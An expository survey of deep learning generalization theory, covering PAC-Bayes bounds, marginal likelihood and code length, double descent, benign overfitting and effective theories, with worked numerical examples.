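Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, examined the functions that untrained networks with random weights compute. They used both Fourier and LZ measures, and cautioned that the measures have no common units. They also built an architecture with no bias toward any frequency, so a preference for low frequencies depends on the network's design.

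The 20-bit functions described earlier would distinguish the hypotheses more clearly. An experimenter could choose training examples on which parity and some irregular function of the first ten bits give the same labels. A network biased toward low frequencies should then learn the irregular function, while one biased toward short programs or small circuits should learn parity.

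## What links PAC-Bayes bounds, marginal likelihood and description length

Different notions of simplicity can rank the same functions differently, but one formula connects PAC-Bayes bounds on test loss from statistics, marginal likelihood from Bayesian inference, and description length from information theory.

A PAC-Bayes bound (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") limits the average loss on new data of a network whose weights someone draws at random from a distribution $q$. The analyst has to choose a prior $\varphi$ before seeing the data. If the $n$ training examples are independent draws from one source, and the loss on any example lies between $a$ and $b$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of training set,

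$$\mathbb E_q[L(w)]\le \mathbb E_q[L_n(w)]+\frac{\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\varphi)+\ln\frac1\delta}{\beta n}+\frac{\beta(b-a)^2}{2}$$

holds for every $q$ at once. Here $L$ is the expected loss on new examples, $L_n$ is the training loss, and $\beta$ is a positive number fixed in advance. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\varphi)=\mathbb E_q[\ln(q/\varphi)]$, measures how far $q$ has moved from the prior, and it is zero only when the two are equal.

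The other two quantities are the marginal likelihood $Z$, whose negative logarithm is the free energy, and the description length. A standard result in coding theory links them. If a sender and receiver agree on a distribution over messages, they can encode a message of probability $P$ in about $-\log_2P$ bits.

### Deriving the shared formula

Take the loss to be logarithmic, so that $e^{-nL_n(w)}$ is the probability that the weights $w$ give to the training data. For a fixed $\beta$, finding the $q$ with the lowest bound means minimizing $\beta n\,\mathbb E_q[L_n]+\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\varphi)$. Setting $\beta=1$ gives the objective

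$$J(q)=n\,\mathbb E_q[L_n(w)]+\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\varphi).$$

By Bayes' rule, the posterior is $p(w\mid D)=\varphi(w)\,e^{-nL_n(w)}/Z$. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$nL_n(w)=-\ln Z+\ln\varphi(w)-\ln p(w\mid D).$$

Substituting this into $J$ cancels the prior and leaves

$$J(q)=-\ln Z+\mathrm{KL}\bigl(q\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid D)\bigr).$$

Since a KL divergence is never negative, the best choice of $q$ is the Bayesian posterior, and the minimum is the free energy. *PAC-Bayesian Theory Meets Bayesian Inference* (Germain, Bach and colleagues, 2016) uses this identity to connect the two fields and traces it to earlier work by Tong Zhang and Peter Grünwald. Minimizing the PAC-Bayes objective and applying Bayes' rule are the same optimization problem.

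### Ten coin tosses

Suppose a coin has an unknown bias $p$, with every value between 0 and 1 equally probable beforehand. Ten tosses give eight heads and two tails in some particular order. The marginal likelihood of that sequence is

$$Z=\int_0^1p^8(1-p)^2\,dp=\frac{8!\,2!}{11!}=\frac1{495},$$

so the sequence has a code of $\log_2495\approx8.95$ bits. A code built for a fair coin needs 10 bits.

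Predicting toss by toss gives the same total. After $h$ heads and $t$ tails, a Bayesian with this prior gives the next toss a probability of $(h+1)/(h+t+2)$ of being heads. If the eight heads come first, their probabilities are $\frac12,\frac23,\dots,\frac89$, which multiply to $\frac19$. The two tails then have probabilities $\frac1{10}$ and $\frac2{11}$, and the product of all ten is $\frac1{495}$. The heads take 3.17 bits together, and the tails take 3.32 and 2.46 bits. A different order changes the number of bits for individual tosses but not the sum. A receiver who starts from the same prior can compute the same probabilities, so the sender never has to transmit $p$.

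Geoffrey Hinton and Drew van Camp reached the same length in 1993 with a scheme that does transmit the weights. In their "bits-back" argument, the sender picks a weight setting at random from $q$, using bits from another message as the source of randomness. The sender transmits the weights, then the data coded using those weights. The receiver can work out $q$ from the data, and from that which random bits the sender used. Since the receiver has now recovered those bits of the other message, the sender can subtract them from the total length.

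In the coin example, suppose the sender rounds $p$ to one of 1,024 equally spaced values and draws 0.75 from the posterior. Sending 0.75 takes 10 bits and sending the tosses takes 7.32. The posterior probability of that value is about 0.003, so the receiver recovers 8.37 bits. The net length is $10+7.32-8.37=8.95$ bits. A finer grid would increase the number of bits needed to send $p$ and the number recovered equally.

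The average net message length for any $q$ is $J(q)$, converted to bits. A sender who ignored the tosses and drew $p$ from the uniform prior would need 14.4 bits on average, 5.5 more than one who drew it from the posterior. This difference is the divergence between the prior and the posterior. Hinton and van Camp trained networks with four hidden neurons to minimize an objective of this kind.

### A guarantee, a belief and a number of bits

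People use the same formula to make different claims. The code length describes one sequence under one agreed code and requires no assumption about where the tosses came from. For a Bayesian who began with even odds between a fair coin and a coin of unknown bias, the same number means that the coin of unknown bias is now about twice as probable as the fair one ($1024/495\approx2.07$). This is a degree of belief, and it is only as reliable as the prior. A PAC-Bayes bound is a statement about repeated sampling, and it can be true even when the prior describes nobody's beliefs well.

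The numbers can also be very different. Germain and colleagues give a tighter bound, based on a result by Olivier Catoni, that depends on the data only through $Z$:

$$\mathbb E_{p(w\mid D)}[L]\le a+\frac{b-a}{1-e^{a-b}}\Bigl[1-e^{a}(\delta Z)^{1/n}\Bigr].$$

The bound requires a bounded loss, so the coin's bias must now lie between 0.1 and 0.9. The same ten tosses then take 8.77 bits to encode, or less than 0.9 bits per toss. But at 95% confidence, the bound on the average loss is 2.1 bits per toss, while predicting 50–50 every time guarantees a loss of only 1 bit per toss. This problem can persist in large samples. If 80% of tosses keep coming up heads, the loss approaches 0.72 bits per toss and the bound approaches 1.32.

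The choice of $\beta$ explains why more data does not close this gap. Bayes' rule corresponds to $\beta=1$, which makes the last term of the general bound $(b-a)^2/2$ for every $n$. With $\beta=1/\sqrt n$ the bound converges to the training loss, but its minimizer is a tempered posterior, which gives the data less weight than Bayes' rule does. Log loss is also a problem because, as *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (2021) points out, it is rarely bounded.

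The guarantee also disappears if the analyst chooses the prior after seeing the data. A model that predicts exactly the observed sequence of ten tosses has a marginal likelihood of 1 and a code length of zero bits, but it is useless for predicting the eleventh toss. There are 1,024 such models, one for each sequence, and telling the receiver which one to use takes 10 bits, the same as the fair-coin code. Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022) make the corresponding point about bounds in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization*. Comparing $k$ models adds $\ln k$ to the complexity term, and tuning a continuous prior by gradient descent searches infinitely many models.

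### When the marginal likelihood picks the worse model

Even with priors fixed in advance, a higher marginal likelihood need not mean better predictions after training. Lotfi and colleagues generated 100 noisy points from a sum of sine and cosine waves with nine frequencies. They compared a model with all nine frequencies to one with only three, giving every coefficient the same broad prior. The nine-frequency model fitted the true function much better, but its log marginal likelihood was 28.9, against 53.8 for the three-frequency model. This difference means that the three-frequency model encodes the data in about 36 fewer bits.

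Predicting the data one point at a time shows how this can happen. The total code length includes the early predictions, when the flexible model had seen little data and its broad prior allowed large errors. It predicted better than the simple model after about 50 points, but its total code length remained longer until point 297. Someone choosing a model to predict the next point should compare recent predictions rather than totals. Lotfi and colleagues therefore propose a conditional marginal likelihood, which leaves out the early terms, and the nine-frequency model scored better on that measure. Giving its coefficients a prior of the right scale also fixed the problem.

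They found a similar mismatch among 25 image classifiers on CIFAR-100, a dataset of images in 100 classes. With a narrow prior, networks with a higher marginal likelihood tended to be more accurate. With broad priors, the correlation became negative, although the prior had little effect on accuracy. This evidence is harder to interpret than the wave example because they had to estimate the marginal likelihood with a Gaussian approximation around one solution, which penalizes large networks too heavily.

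The mismatch does not contradict the theorem of Germain and colleagues. A bound limits how bad the loss can be, so a model with a looser bound may still have a lower loss. The bound also applies to single draws from the posterior, and averaging the predictions of many draws can give a lower loss.

### Bounds for real networks

For many years, bounds on the error of large networks were vacuous, meaning no better than what one could say without any training data. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, obtained some of the first useful ones for networks with millions of weights. They trained networks with SGD on a two-class version of MNIST. Starting from the trained weights, they then used gradient descent to find a Gaussian distribution over weights that minimized a PAC-Bayes bound. The PAC-Bayes bounds on test error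 were between 16% and 22%, while held-out images gave a bound of about 3%. Guessing would get about half the images wrong, so the PAC-Bayes bounds guaranteed most of the networks' advantage over chance. The bounds apply to a network that redraws its weights from the Gaussian for every prediction, not to the one SGD produced.

The method works only if the trained weights lie in a large region of low error, since otherwise $q$ would have to be narrow and far from the prior. Dziugaite and Roy suspected that SGD finds good solutions only in such regions, but the bound doesn't show why SGD would end up there.

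Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, bounded the loss of language models from the Pythia family, whose training data and intermediate checkpoints are public. They used checkpoints with about 20 training tokens (words or pieces of words) per weight, roughly the ratio that makes best use of a fixed computing budget. Their complexity term is

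$$\mathcal C\approx\frac{\text{weights}}{\text{tokens}}\times\text{bits per weight}\times\ln2,$$

which is about 0.1 when each weight takes 3 bits. In their worked estimate, this complexity contributes 1.2 nats per token to the bound (a nat is 1.44 bits). Rounding the weights, limiting the worst-case loss and allowing for variation in the loss bring the total to about 1.8. The training loss is around 2 nats, so the bound on the loss is about 3.8, against 11 for random guessing. A loss of 2 nats corresponds to choosing among about 7 equally likely tokens, and 3.8 to choosing among about 45.

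This improves substantially on bounds that treat whole documents as the examples, which required compressing the models so severely that they became much worse. But "generalization" here means performance when each token of the training text is redrawn with the text before it kept the same, so the bound doesn't cover new documents. And it applies only to a compressed version of the model, with rounded weights and slightly smoothed predictions.

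Finzi and colleagues also measured complexity with the toss-by-toss code. The sender and receiver start with identical untrained networks, and after each piece of text both update their copies in the same way. The total message length is the area under the training loss curve. Subtracting what the text would cost with the final network leaves an estimate of the information the network has absorbed:

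$$\sum_k\bigl[\text{loss on token }k\text{ during training}-\text{loss on token }k\text{ at the end}\bigr].$$

The complexity estimated from the loss curve grew roughly like the square root of the number of weights. At Pythia's sizes, this estimate was larger than the one from counting the bits in the weights, but the trends cross somewhere between 20 and 30 billion weights. If the trends continue, complexity per token falls as models grow, which lowers the bound. The researchers acknowledge that the loss curve shows that the complexity is low but not why. A tighter bound also does not identify a better network. Lotfi and colleagues note that the compression needed for the tightest bounds usually hurts test performance, while adding weights usually improves it and loosens the bounds.

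### The objection to uniform convergence

The capacity bounds that failed in the random-label experiment hold for every function in a class at once, a property called uniform convergence. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, proved that such bounds can fail even when the class contains only the functions that gradient descent produces. They constructed problems where gradient descent finds classifiers with test error below some small $\epsilon$, but two-sided uniform convergence over just those classifiers gives no guarantee better than $1-\epsilon$.

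In a simple example of this kind, each input has one signal coordinate, equal to its label $y=\pm1$, and a million noise coordinates whose squares add up to about 200. One step of gradient descent from zero on 100 examples gives weights proportional to $\sum_i y_ix_i$. On a new input, the signal contributes 100 toward the correct answer, and the noise contributes only about 2 in either direction, because the new input's noise is almost perpendicular to the noise in the training examples. The classifier is therefore almost always right. Reversing the sign of the noise in every training example gives a training set that was just as likely as the original. On each of these reversed examples, the noise contributes about 200 toward the wrong answer, so the same classifier gets all of them wrong. A two-sided bound that holds for every classifier in the class on typical training sets has to allow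 for this gap of nearly 100 percentage points between training error and test error.

In this example, the training error is too high, which is harmless to someone who only wants an upper limit on test error. The restriction to two-sided bounds therefore matters. Nagarajan's thesis, *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021), adds that uniform convergence may still work when training includes explicit regularization such as weight decay. The result is also consistent with the classical theorem that a class is learnable only if uniform convergence holds for it. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) explains that learnability concerns every possible data distribution, while the puzzle about deep learning concerns particular algorithms on particular data.

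The useful bounds for MNIST and Pythia show that bounds computed from training data don't always fail. But they cover randomized or compressed versions of the trained networks, so they don't fully answer the objection for the networks themselves.

### Code length and the learning coefficient

The shortest average bits-back code has the length of the free energy, so the expansion of the free energy in terms of the learning coefficient $\lambda$ also gives the length of that code. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) proved a corresponding result for a two-part code, in which the sender transmits a model and then the data, without getting any bits back. This code is longer than an ideal code built from the true distribution by $\lambda\log n-(m-1)\log\log n$ plus a bounded term, just as in the free energy.

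In this construction, the sender and receiver agree on a finite list of distributions that covers the whole model to within a tolerance $\epsilon$. A distribution that occupies a larger volume of weight space gets a shorter code. A smaller $\epsilon$ shortens the code for the data but lengthens the code for the model, and the best compromise is an $\epsilon$ proportional to $1/n$. The model's code length is then minus the logarithm of the volume at that tolerance, which is the quantity that $\lambda$ describes.

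The coin has one ordinary parameter, so $\lambda=1/2$ and $m=1$. A code for a coin known to land heads 80% of the time would use 7.22 bits for the ten tosses, so not knowing the bias added 1.73 bits. The leading term, $\frac12\log_2n$, is 1.66 bits. For 800 heads in 1,000 tosses, the added length and the leading term are both 4.98 bits. The match is close partly because the remaining constant happens to be almost zero at 80% heads.

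Urdshals and colleagues also tested whether networks with a higher estimated $\lambda$ are harder to compress. They rounded the weights of Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights to a limited number of values, and found the fewest values that kept the increase in loss below 0.5. Over much of training, this number rose almost linearly with the estimate of $\lambda$. The straight-line fits had $R^2$ of at least 0.98, though they excluded some checkpoints. Replacing weight matrices with smaller factors gave a similar but looser relationship.

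The experiment is weaker support for the theory than those fits suggest. The theorem assumes independent data and a model that can represent the true distribution exactly. To connect it with rounding, the researchers use an informal argument, which gives

$$\text{bits per weight}\approx\frac{\lambda}{d}\log_2\frac1\epsilon$$

for a model with $d$ weights. This predicts a straight line for the logarithm of the number of allowed values, whereas they report one for the number itself. The size is also wrong. Their estimates of $\lambda$ are in the hundreds, for models with at least 14 million weights, so the formula gives less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per weight. Either the estimates are far too low, which Urdshals and colleagues consider possible, or a constant that the formula leaves out accounts for nearly all the bits. And both quantities mostly rise during training, so plotting the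 number of allowed values against the training step gives curves of much the same shape.

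## Competing explanations of double descent and benign overfitting

Researchers have proposed several theories to explain the same two patterns in test error, so these patterns are a good place to look for real competition. Statistics textbooks traditionally describe a U-shaped curve, in which test error falls as a model gains parameters and captures more of the real pattern in the data, then rises as the model starts to fit noise. In double descent, the error falls, rises to a peak near the point where the model can only just fit the training data, and then falls again as the model keeps growing. Mikhail Belkin and colleagues named and popularized the phenomenon in 2019, although physicists had reported a similar curve thirty years earlier. In benign overfitting, a model fits noisy training labels perfectly but still predicts new examples almost as well as possible.

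### A case with an exact formula

Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, calculated double descent exactly for linear regression. There are $n$ training examples with $p$ inputs each. The inputs are isotropic, which here means independent and with a variance of 1. The labels are a linear function of the inputs plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and the squares of the true coefficients add up to $r^2$. If $p$ is greater than $n$, the researchers use the perfect fit with the smallest norm, which is the one gradient descent from zero finds. Let $\gamma=p/n$. When $n$ and $p$ are both large, the excess risk is

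$$R=\begin{cases}\sigma^2\,\dfrac{\gamma}{1-\gamma} & \text{for }\gamma<1,\\[2ex] \dfrac{\sigma^2}{\gamma-1}+r^2\Bigl(1-\dfrac1\gamma\Bigr) & \text{for }\gamma>1.\end{cases}$$

Excess risk is the expected squared error on a new example, apart from the noise in its own label. The terms with $\sigma^2$ are variance, the error that comes from fitting noise. The term with $r^2$ is bias, the part of the true function that the fit misses on average. With $\sigma^2=r^2=1$, the formula gives these values:

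| $\gamma$ | Variance | Bias | Excess risk | Squared norm of the fit | Excess risk with the best ridge penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.41 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 10 | 0.59 |
| 1.1 | 10 | 0.09 | 10.1 | 10.9 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.78 |

More data can therefore make predictions worse. With 500 inputs, going from 250 examples to about 455 raises the excess risk from 1.5 to 10.1. A second descent doesn't imply good predictions either. Setting every coefficient to zero gives an excess risk of 1, which is lower than that of the smallest-norm fit at every $\gamma$ above 1.

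The peak comes from the variance. For a single training example with $p$ Gaussian inputs $x$ and label $y$, the smallest-norm fit is $w=xy/\|x\|^2$, so label noise $\varepsilon$ with variance $\sigma^2$ adds an error to the coefficients with squared length $\varepsilon^2/\|x\|^2$. The average of $1/\|x\|^2$ is infinite for one or two inputs and $1/(p-2)$ for more. The variance of the fit is therefore $\sigma^2$ with three inputs but only $0.1\sigma^2$ with twelve, because the noise spreads over more coefficients. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that this contradicts only the expectation that variance always rises with the number of parameters, not the decomposition of error into bias and variance.

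The last column of the table shows ridge regression, which adds a penalty on the sum of squared coefficients. Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, proved that with isotropic Gaussian inputs and the best penalty, more data never increases the expected error. When $\sigma^2=r^2=1$ and the numbers of samples and coefficients are large, their formula gives an excess risk of $(\sqrt{1+4\gamma^2}-1)/2\gamma$, which has no peak. This ridge fit is also the posterior mean for a Bayesian whose prior gives each coefficient a variance of $r^2/p$.

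Nakkiran and colleagues found that tuned penalties also removed the peak in experiments with random features and convolutional networks. But they constructed a case with non-Gaussian inputs and uneven noise where more data hurts even with a tuned penalty. Hastie and colleagues found that when inputs are noisy measurements of a few hidden factors, the best penalty at high $\gamma$ is zero.

### When fitting noise does little harm

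In the isotropic model, fitting noise becomes harmless only when the fit has learned almost nothing. At $\gamma=101$ the variance is just $0.01\sigma^2$, but the bias is $0.99r^2$. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out when a smallest-norm fit can avoid both problems. Their answer depends on the variances $\mu_1\ge\mu_2\ge\dots$ of the inputs along their principal directions. Up to constants, the noise contributes

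$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{k^*}{n}+\frac{n}{R_{k^*}}\right),\qquad R_k=\frac{\bigl(\sum_{i>k}\mu_i\bigr)^2}{\sum_{i>k}\mu_i^2},$$

where $k^*$ is the smallest $k$ for which $\sum_{i>k}\mu_i$ is at least a constant times $n\mu_{k+1}$. For overfitting to be benign, both fractions have to be small, and so does $\sum_i\mu_i/(n\mu_1)$, which limits the loss of signal.

Suppose there are 1,000 examples, ten directions with variance 1, and 100,000 directions with variance 0.001. The expression in brackets is then $0.01+0.01$. The predictions depend on the data through the matrix $XX^\top$, where the rows of $X$ are the training inputs. The weak directions add roughly 100 times the identity matrix to this matrix, which has the same effect as a ridge penalty of 100 on the ten strong coefficients and shrinks them by about 9%. Benign overfitting in this example is therefore a form of ridge regression, with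 the rest of the noise fitted in the weak directions, where new examples hardly vary.

The condition is hard to meet if the inputs have infinitely many dimensions and the $\mu_k$ are fixed. Among sequences of the form $k^{-a}\ln^{-b}(k+1)$, overfitting is benign only for $a=1$ and $b>1$. The condition is much easier to meet if the number of dimensions is finite but grows faster than $n$, since a small amount of noise, equal in every direction, can then be enough.

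These results assume that the inputs are built from independent components with light tails, and that the fit has the smallest Euclidean norm. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) reports that Gaussian and non-Gaussian data can behave very differently, for example when the fit instead minimizes the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients. *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (2021) derives a similar condition on the covariance from a bound that holds for all perfect fits below a certain norm. Nagarajan and Kolter's examples therefore don't rule out every explanation based on uniform convergence.

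### One axis or two

Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, argue that double descent outside deep learning comes from plotting two kinds of growth on one axis. They repeated Belkin's experiments on 10,000 MNIST images. The tree experiment increases the number of parameters first by adding leaves to a single tree and then, when that tree can't grow further, by adding more trees and averaging them. Error is U-shaped or L-shaped when plotted against either kind of growth alone, and a second descent appears only where the experiment switches between them. Switching earlier moved the peak or removed it.

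The second axis is less obvious in linear regression. Curth and colleagues prove that the smallest-norm fit is equivalent to ordinary least squares on $n$ features built from the inputs without using the labels. Adding inputs beyond $n$ improves those features without adding fitted coefficients. By changing how many features they fitted and when they added extra inputs, they produced several peaks, including some away from $p=n$.

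They also propose an effective number of parameters. All their methods predict with a weighted sum of the training labels, and the effective number is $n$ times the sum of the squared weights, averaged over test inputs. The double descent curves became U-shaped when plotted against this number.

In linear regression, however, the average sum of squared weights is the variance divided by $\sigma^2$. In the isotropic example, the effective number of parameters is $n$, $9n$, $10n$ and $n$ at the four values of $\gamma$, exactly following the variance column. Allerbo and Schön (2026), in *A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity*, object that this measure is more or less defined by the generalization error. The measure is therefore a useful redescription of the peak, but it can't be an independent cause of the peak.

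Allerbo and Schön instead measure complexity by how different a model's feature vectors are for different inputs, calculated as one minus the vectors' average squared cosine similarity. For a linear model with isotropic Gaussian inputs, this equals $1-1/p$, which rises steadily with $p$, so error plotted against it still shows double descent. Their measure describes what a model could fit, while Curth and colleagues' describes how the fitted model uses the training labels. Whether double descent violates the U-shaped curve therefore depends on which measure of complexity error is plotted against.

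### Soft preferences and Bayesian scores

*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) explains both double descent and benign overfitting by a soft inductive bias, a preference for simple solutions that doesn't rule out complex ones. One example is a 150th-order polynomial with a penalty that increases with the order of each term. It fits simple data mostly with low-order terms but can fit pure noise. Wilson also cites a Gaussian process that fits CIFAR-10 perfectly with some labels altered and still generalizes reasonably, although it gets steadily worse as more labels change. This result is weaker than benign overfitting as Bartlett and colleagues define it, which requires nearly optimal predictions.

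For double descent, Wilson uses the effective dimensionality of the loss,

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\sum_i\frac{h_i}{h_i+c},$$

where the $h_i$ are the curvatures of the loss in different directions and $c$ is a constant. This roughly counts the directions that the data determine. In a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-100, it rose with width up to the point where the network could fit the data, then fell along with the test loss. Wilson says the same explanation covers linear models.

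Curth and colleagues had already denied this, and the algebra supports them. In linear regression, the curvatures are the eigenvalues of $X^\top X$. Adding an input can't lower any of the nonzero ones, so $N_{\text{eff}}$ can't fall if $c$ is fixed. In the isotropic example, with the eigenvalues divided by $n$ and $c=0.1$, $N_{\text{eff}}$ rises from $0.77n$ at $\gamma=1.1$ to $0.92n$ at $\gamma=2$, while the excess risk falls from 10.1 to 1.5. Wilson plots a fall for one linear model, which must come from rescaling the inputs, a changing constant or some other difference in the calculation.

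Wilson's other explanation for linear models, the preference for a small norm, works better because the squared norm in the table rises and falls with the excess risk. But a smaller norm doesn't always mean a smaller excess risk. When $r^2=5$, the lowest excess risk above the threshold is about 3.5, at $\gamma\approx1.8$. By $\gamma=10$ the squared norm has fallen from 4.0 to 0.6, but the excess risk has risen to 4.6 because the fit misses more of the signal.

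Bayesian criteria can also compare models that fit the data perfectly. Standard criteria such as BIC aren't suitable for this because they penalize the number of parameters and assume much more data than parameters. Hodgkinson, van der Heide and colleagues (2023) proved in *The Interpolating Information Criterion for Overparameterized Models* that every overparameterized model has an underparameterized counterpart with the same marginal likelihood, and that this likelihood is easier to approximate for the counterpart.

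A linear model with noiseless labels shows why the marginal likelihood needn't penalize extra parameters. If each coefficient has a Gaussian prior of variance $\tau^2$ and $\hat w$ is the smallest-norm fit, then

$$-\ln Z=\frac{\|\hat w\|^2}{2\tau^2}+\frac12\ln\det\bigl(2\pi\tau^2XX^\top\bigr).$$

The parameter count doesn't appear in the formula, and the large norm near the threshold makes the score worse there. For a typical training set of 1,000 examples with $\sigma^2=r^2=1$ and the best $\tau$, $-\ln Z$ is about 470 nats lower at $\gamma=2$ than at $\gamma=1.1$, and the test error is lower too. *A PAC-Bayesian Perspective on the Interpolating Information Criterion* (2023) connects the criterion to bounds on test error, and *A Regularization-Sharpness Tradeoff for Linear Interpolators* (2026) applies it to linear models. As with any marginal likelihood, a better score doesn't guarantee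 better predictions.

### Which explanations compete

| Claims compared | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Variance peak and Bartlett's condition | Different questions | One says where error is highest, the other when fitting noise costs almost nothing |
| Variance peak and Curth's effective parameters | The same result in other words, for linear regression | Each can be calculated from the other |
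| "The peak is at $p=n$" and "the peak can be moved" | Different regimes | Curth's moved peaks come from fitting fewer than $n$ features |
| Variance peak and Wilson's effective dimensionality | Real competition, for linear regression | Effective dimensionality rises where error falls |
| Curth and Wilson on effective dimensionality | Real competition | They disagree about whether it can explain the linear case |
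| Bartlett and Curth | Different questions | One concerns the inputs, the other how to measure complexity |
| Bartlett and Wilson on benign overfitting | Different questions | Nearly optimal predictions are a stricter standard than reasonable ones |
| Bayesian criteria and each of the other explanations | Different questions | A criterion scores a model and prior on one dataset, but doesn't say which fit training finds |

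None of the linear results shows which explanation holds for deep networks. Hastie and colleagues connect their model to networks only in the lazy regime, and Curth and colleagues deliberately left out deep learning. *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression* (2026) gives a bound that separates possible causes, but states that it has no tight formula for the error of deep networks. Wilson's ResNet result is direct evidence about a deep network, but it is a correlation between effective dimensionality and test loss, which doesn't show that one causes the other.

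### Are these explanations worth having?

In *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025), Jeffares and van der Schaar, two of the three researchers behind the two-axis account, argue that phenomena like double descent don't need explanations of their own. They say the peak rarely matters in practice, because standard training includes regularization and early stopping, and published scaling studies of language models and vision transformers generally don't show it. In their view, deep learning research should be useful, so an explanation that applies only to a rare phenomenon has little value.

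They illustrate the danger with a parody that "explains" both double descent and delayed generalization by counting how many of a network's weights are prime numbers after rounding. This count tracks test performance in their examples, but nobody could learn anything useful from it. They recommend using odd phenomena to test and improve broad theories instead, and they count the rethinking of the bias-variance tradeoff as a success of this approach. They answer the objection that nobody can predict which theories will be useful by arguing that a noisy estimate is still better than a random one.

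The best reply is that an explanation can be specific without being ad hoc. The variance account predicts where the peak will be, how high it will be at a given noise level, and which penalty will remove it. The prime-number parody predicts none of this. Its flaw is that it fails under intervention, since changing a few weights slightly to avoid primes would hardly affect a network's test error, and we can see this without asking whether the parody is useful. The claim that double descent is rare in practice also depends partly on knowing why regularization removes it. Someone who trains a model without a penalty, or with a badly chosen one, needs that explanation to know when to expect the peak.

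Jeffares and van der Schaar could accept much of this, because they object to narrow explanations and the variance account follows from general facts about regression. They are probably right that double descent matters little for the largest language models, many of which, as Wilson notes, aren't overparameterized. It may matter more elsewhere. *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models* (2026) studies it in models that generate data by removing noise, and *Origins and mitigation of double descent in reduced order modeling* (2026) studies it in simplified models of physical systems.

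## Effective theories and renormalization as ways to relate descriptions

In the benign overfitting example, 100,000 weak inputs acted on the ten strong ones like a ridge penalty of 100. Someone who only wants the ten strong coefficients can therefore replace the weak inputs with that penalty. Physicists call this kind of simplified description an effective theory. The theories of deep learning may likewise be coarser and finer descriptions of the same networks.

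### How physicists connect scales

The rule that objects near the ground accelerate at 9.8 m/s² is an effective theory of gravity. Its one constant, $g$, can be measured by dropping a stone, without knowing the Earth's mass $M$ or radius $R$. The rule becomes less accurate with height, because gravity at height $h$ is weaker by a fraction of about $2h/R$, which is 0.3% at 10 kilometers. Newton's theory covers a wider range and gives the constant as $g=GM/R^2$, where $G$ is the gravitational constant. If that formula gave 12 m/s² instead of 9.8, at least one of the two theories would be wrong about falling stones.

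Two effective theories are stages of one description if someone can derive the coarser one, including the values of its constants, from the finer one. They compete if both apply to the same measurement and their predictions differ by more than their stated errors.

Renormalization is a way to calculate how the constants change with scale. Mehta and Schwab (2014), in *An exact mapping between the Variational Renormalization Group and Deep Learning*, illustrate it with a row of magnetic spins, each pointing up or down, where neighbors tend to align with strength $J$. Averaging over every second spin leaves a row with twice the spacing and a new strength $J'$, where

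$$\tanh J'=\tanh^2 J.$$

Repeating this step from $J=1$ gives strengths of 0.66, 0.35, 0.11 and 0.01. Strengths of 1 and 0.66 both correctly describe the same magnet, at different spacings, and both give a correlation of 0.58 between spins that were originally two places apart.

Some constants shrink and others grow. *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* (2016), by Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick, has a toy model of images in which an image's probability depends on its brightness $\phi$ through the sum over all pixels of

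$$y_0\phi^2+y_1(\nabla\phi)^2+y_2(\nabla^2\phi)^2+\dots$$

Replacing each block of $b\times b$ pixels with a suitably scaled average multiplies $y_i$ by $b^{2-2i}$. With 8-by-8 blocks, $y_0$ grows by a factor of 64, $y_1$ stays the same, and $y_2$ shrinks by a factor of 64. Physicists call terms that grow "relevant" and terms that shrink "irrelevant". Two collections of images that differ only in $y_2$ look nearly the same at low resolution. Physicists explain universality the same way. Materials made of different atoms can behave alike at large scales because they differ only in irrelevant terms.

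### Corrections to infinite width

In *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*, Roberts, Yaida and Hanin develop an effective theory of deep networks. They expand the trained function around the starting weights $\theta$:

$$f(x;\theta^\star)=f(x;\theta)+(\theta^\star-\theta)\frac{df}{d\theta}+\frac12(\theta^\star-\theta)^2\frac{d^2f}{d\theta^2}+\dots$$

This formula is hard to use because it has infinitely many terms, the terms are random functions that depend on one another, and the final weights $\theta^\star$ depend on everything that happened in training. These problems disappear in the kernel limit, where only the first two terms matter, those terms are statistically independent, and the trained function has a Gaussian distribution. But in this limit the features never change, and the choice of learning algorithm doesn't affect the result.

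The book therefore treats the kernel limit as a first approximation and adds corrections in powers of $1/n$, where $n$ is the width. Computing the first correction requires the function and its first three derivatives. The corrected distribution is nearly Gaussian, depends on the learning algorithm, and reflects some feature learning.

How wide a network has to be for this to work depends on its depth $L$. A deep linear network with random weights shows why. If the weights in each $n$-by-$n$ layer have variance $1/n$, a layer multiplies the squared length of the signal by a random factor with mean 1 and variance $2/n$. These factors multiply, so after $L$ layers the variance of the squared length, relative to its squared mean, is

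$$\Bigl(1+\frac2n\Bigr)^L-1\approx e^{2L/n}-1.$$

This is 2% for 10 layers of width 1,000, about 620% for 100 layers of width 100, and about 640% for 1,000 layers of width 1,000. Making a network wider doesn't bring it closer to the limit if its depth grows in proportion.

The ratio $L/n$ therefore determines which description, if any, applies. When it is close to zero, the kernel limit is a decent description. When it is small but not negligible, adding the first correction should be enough. When it is large, networks with different random starting weights behave so differently that no effective description of this kind exists. Residual connections allow a larger ratio before this happens.

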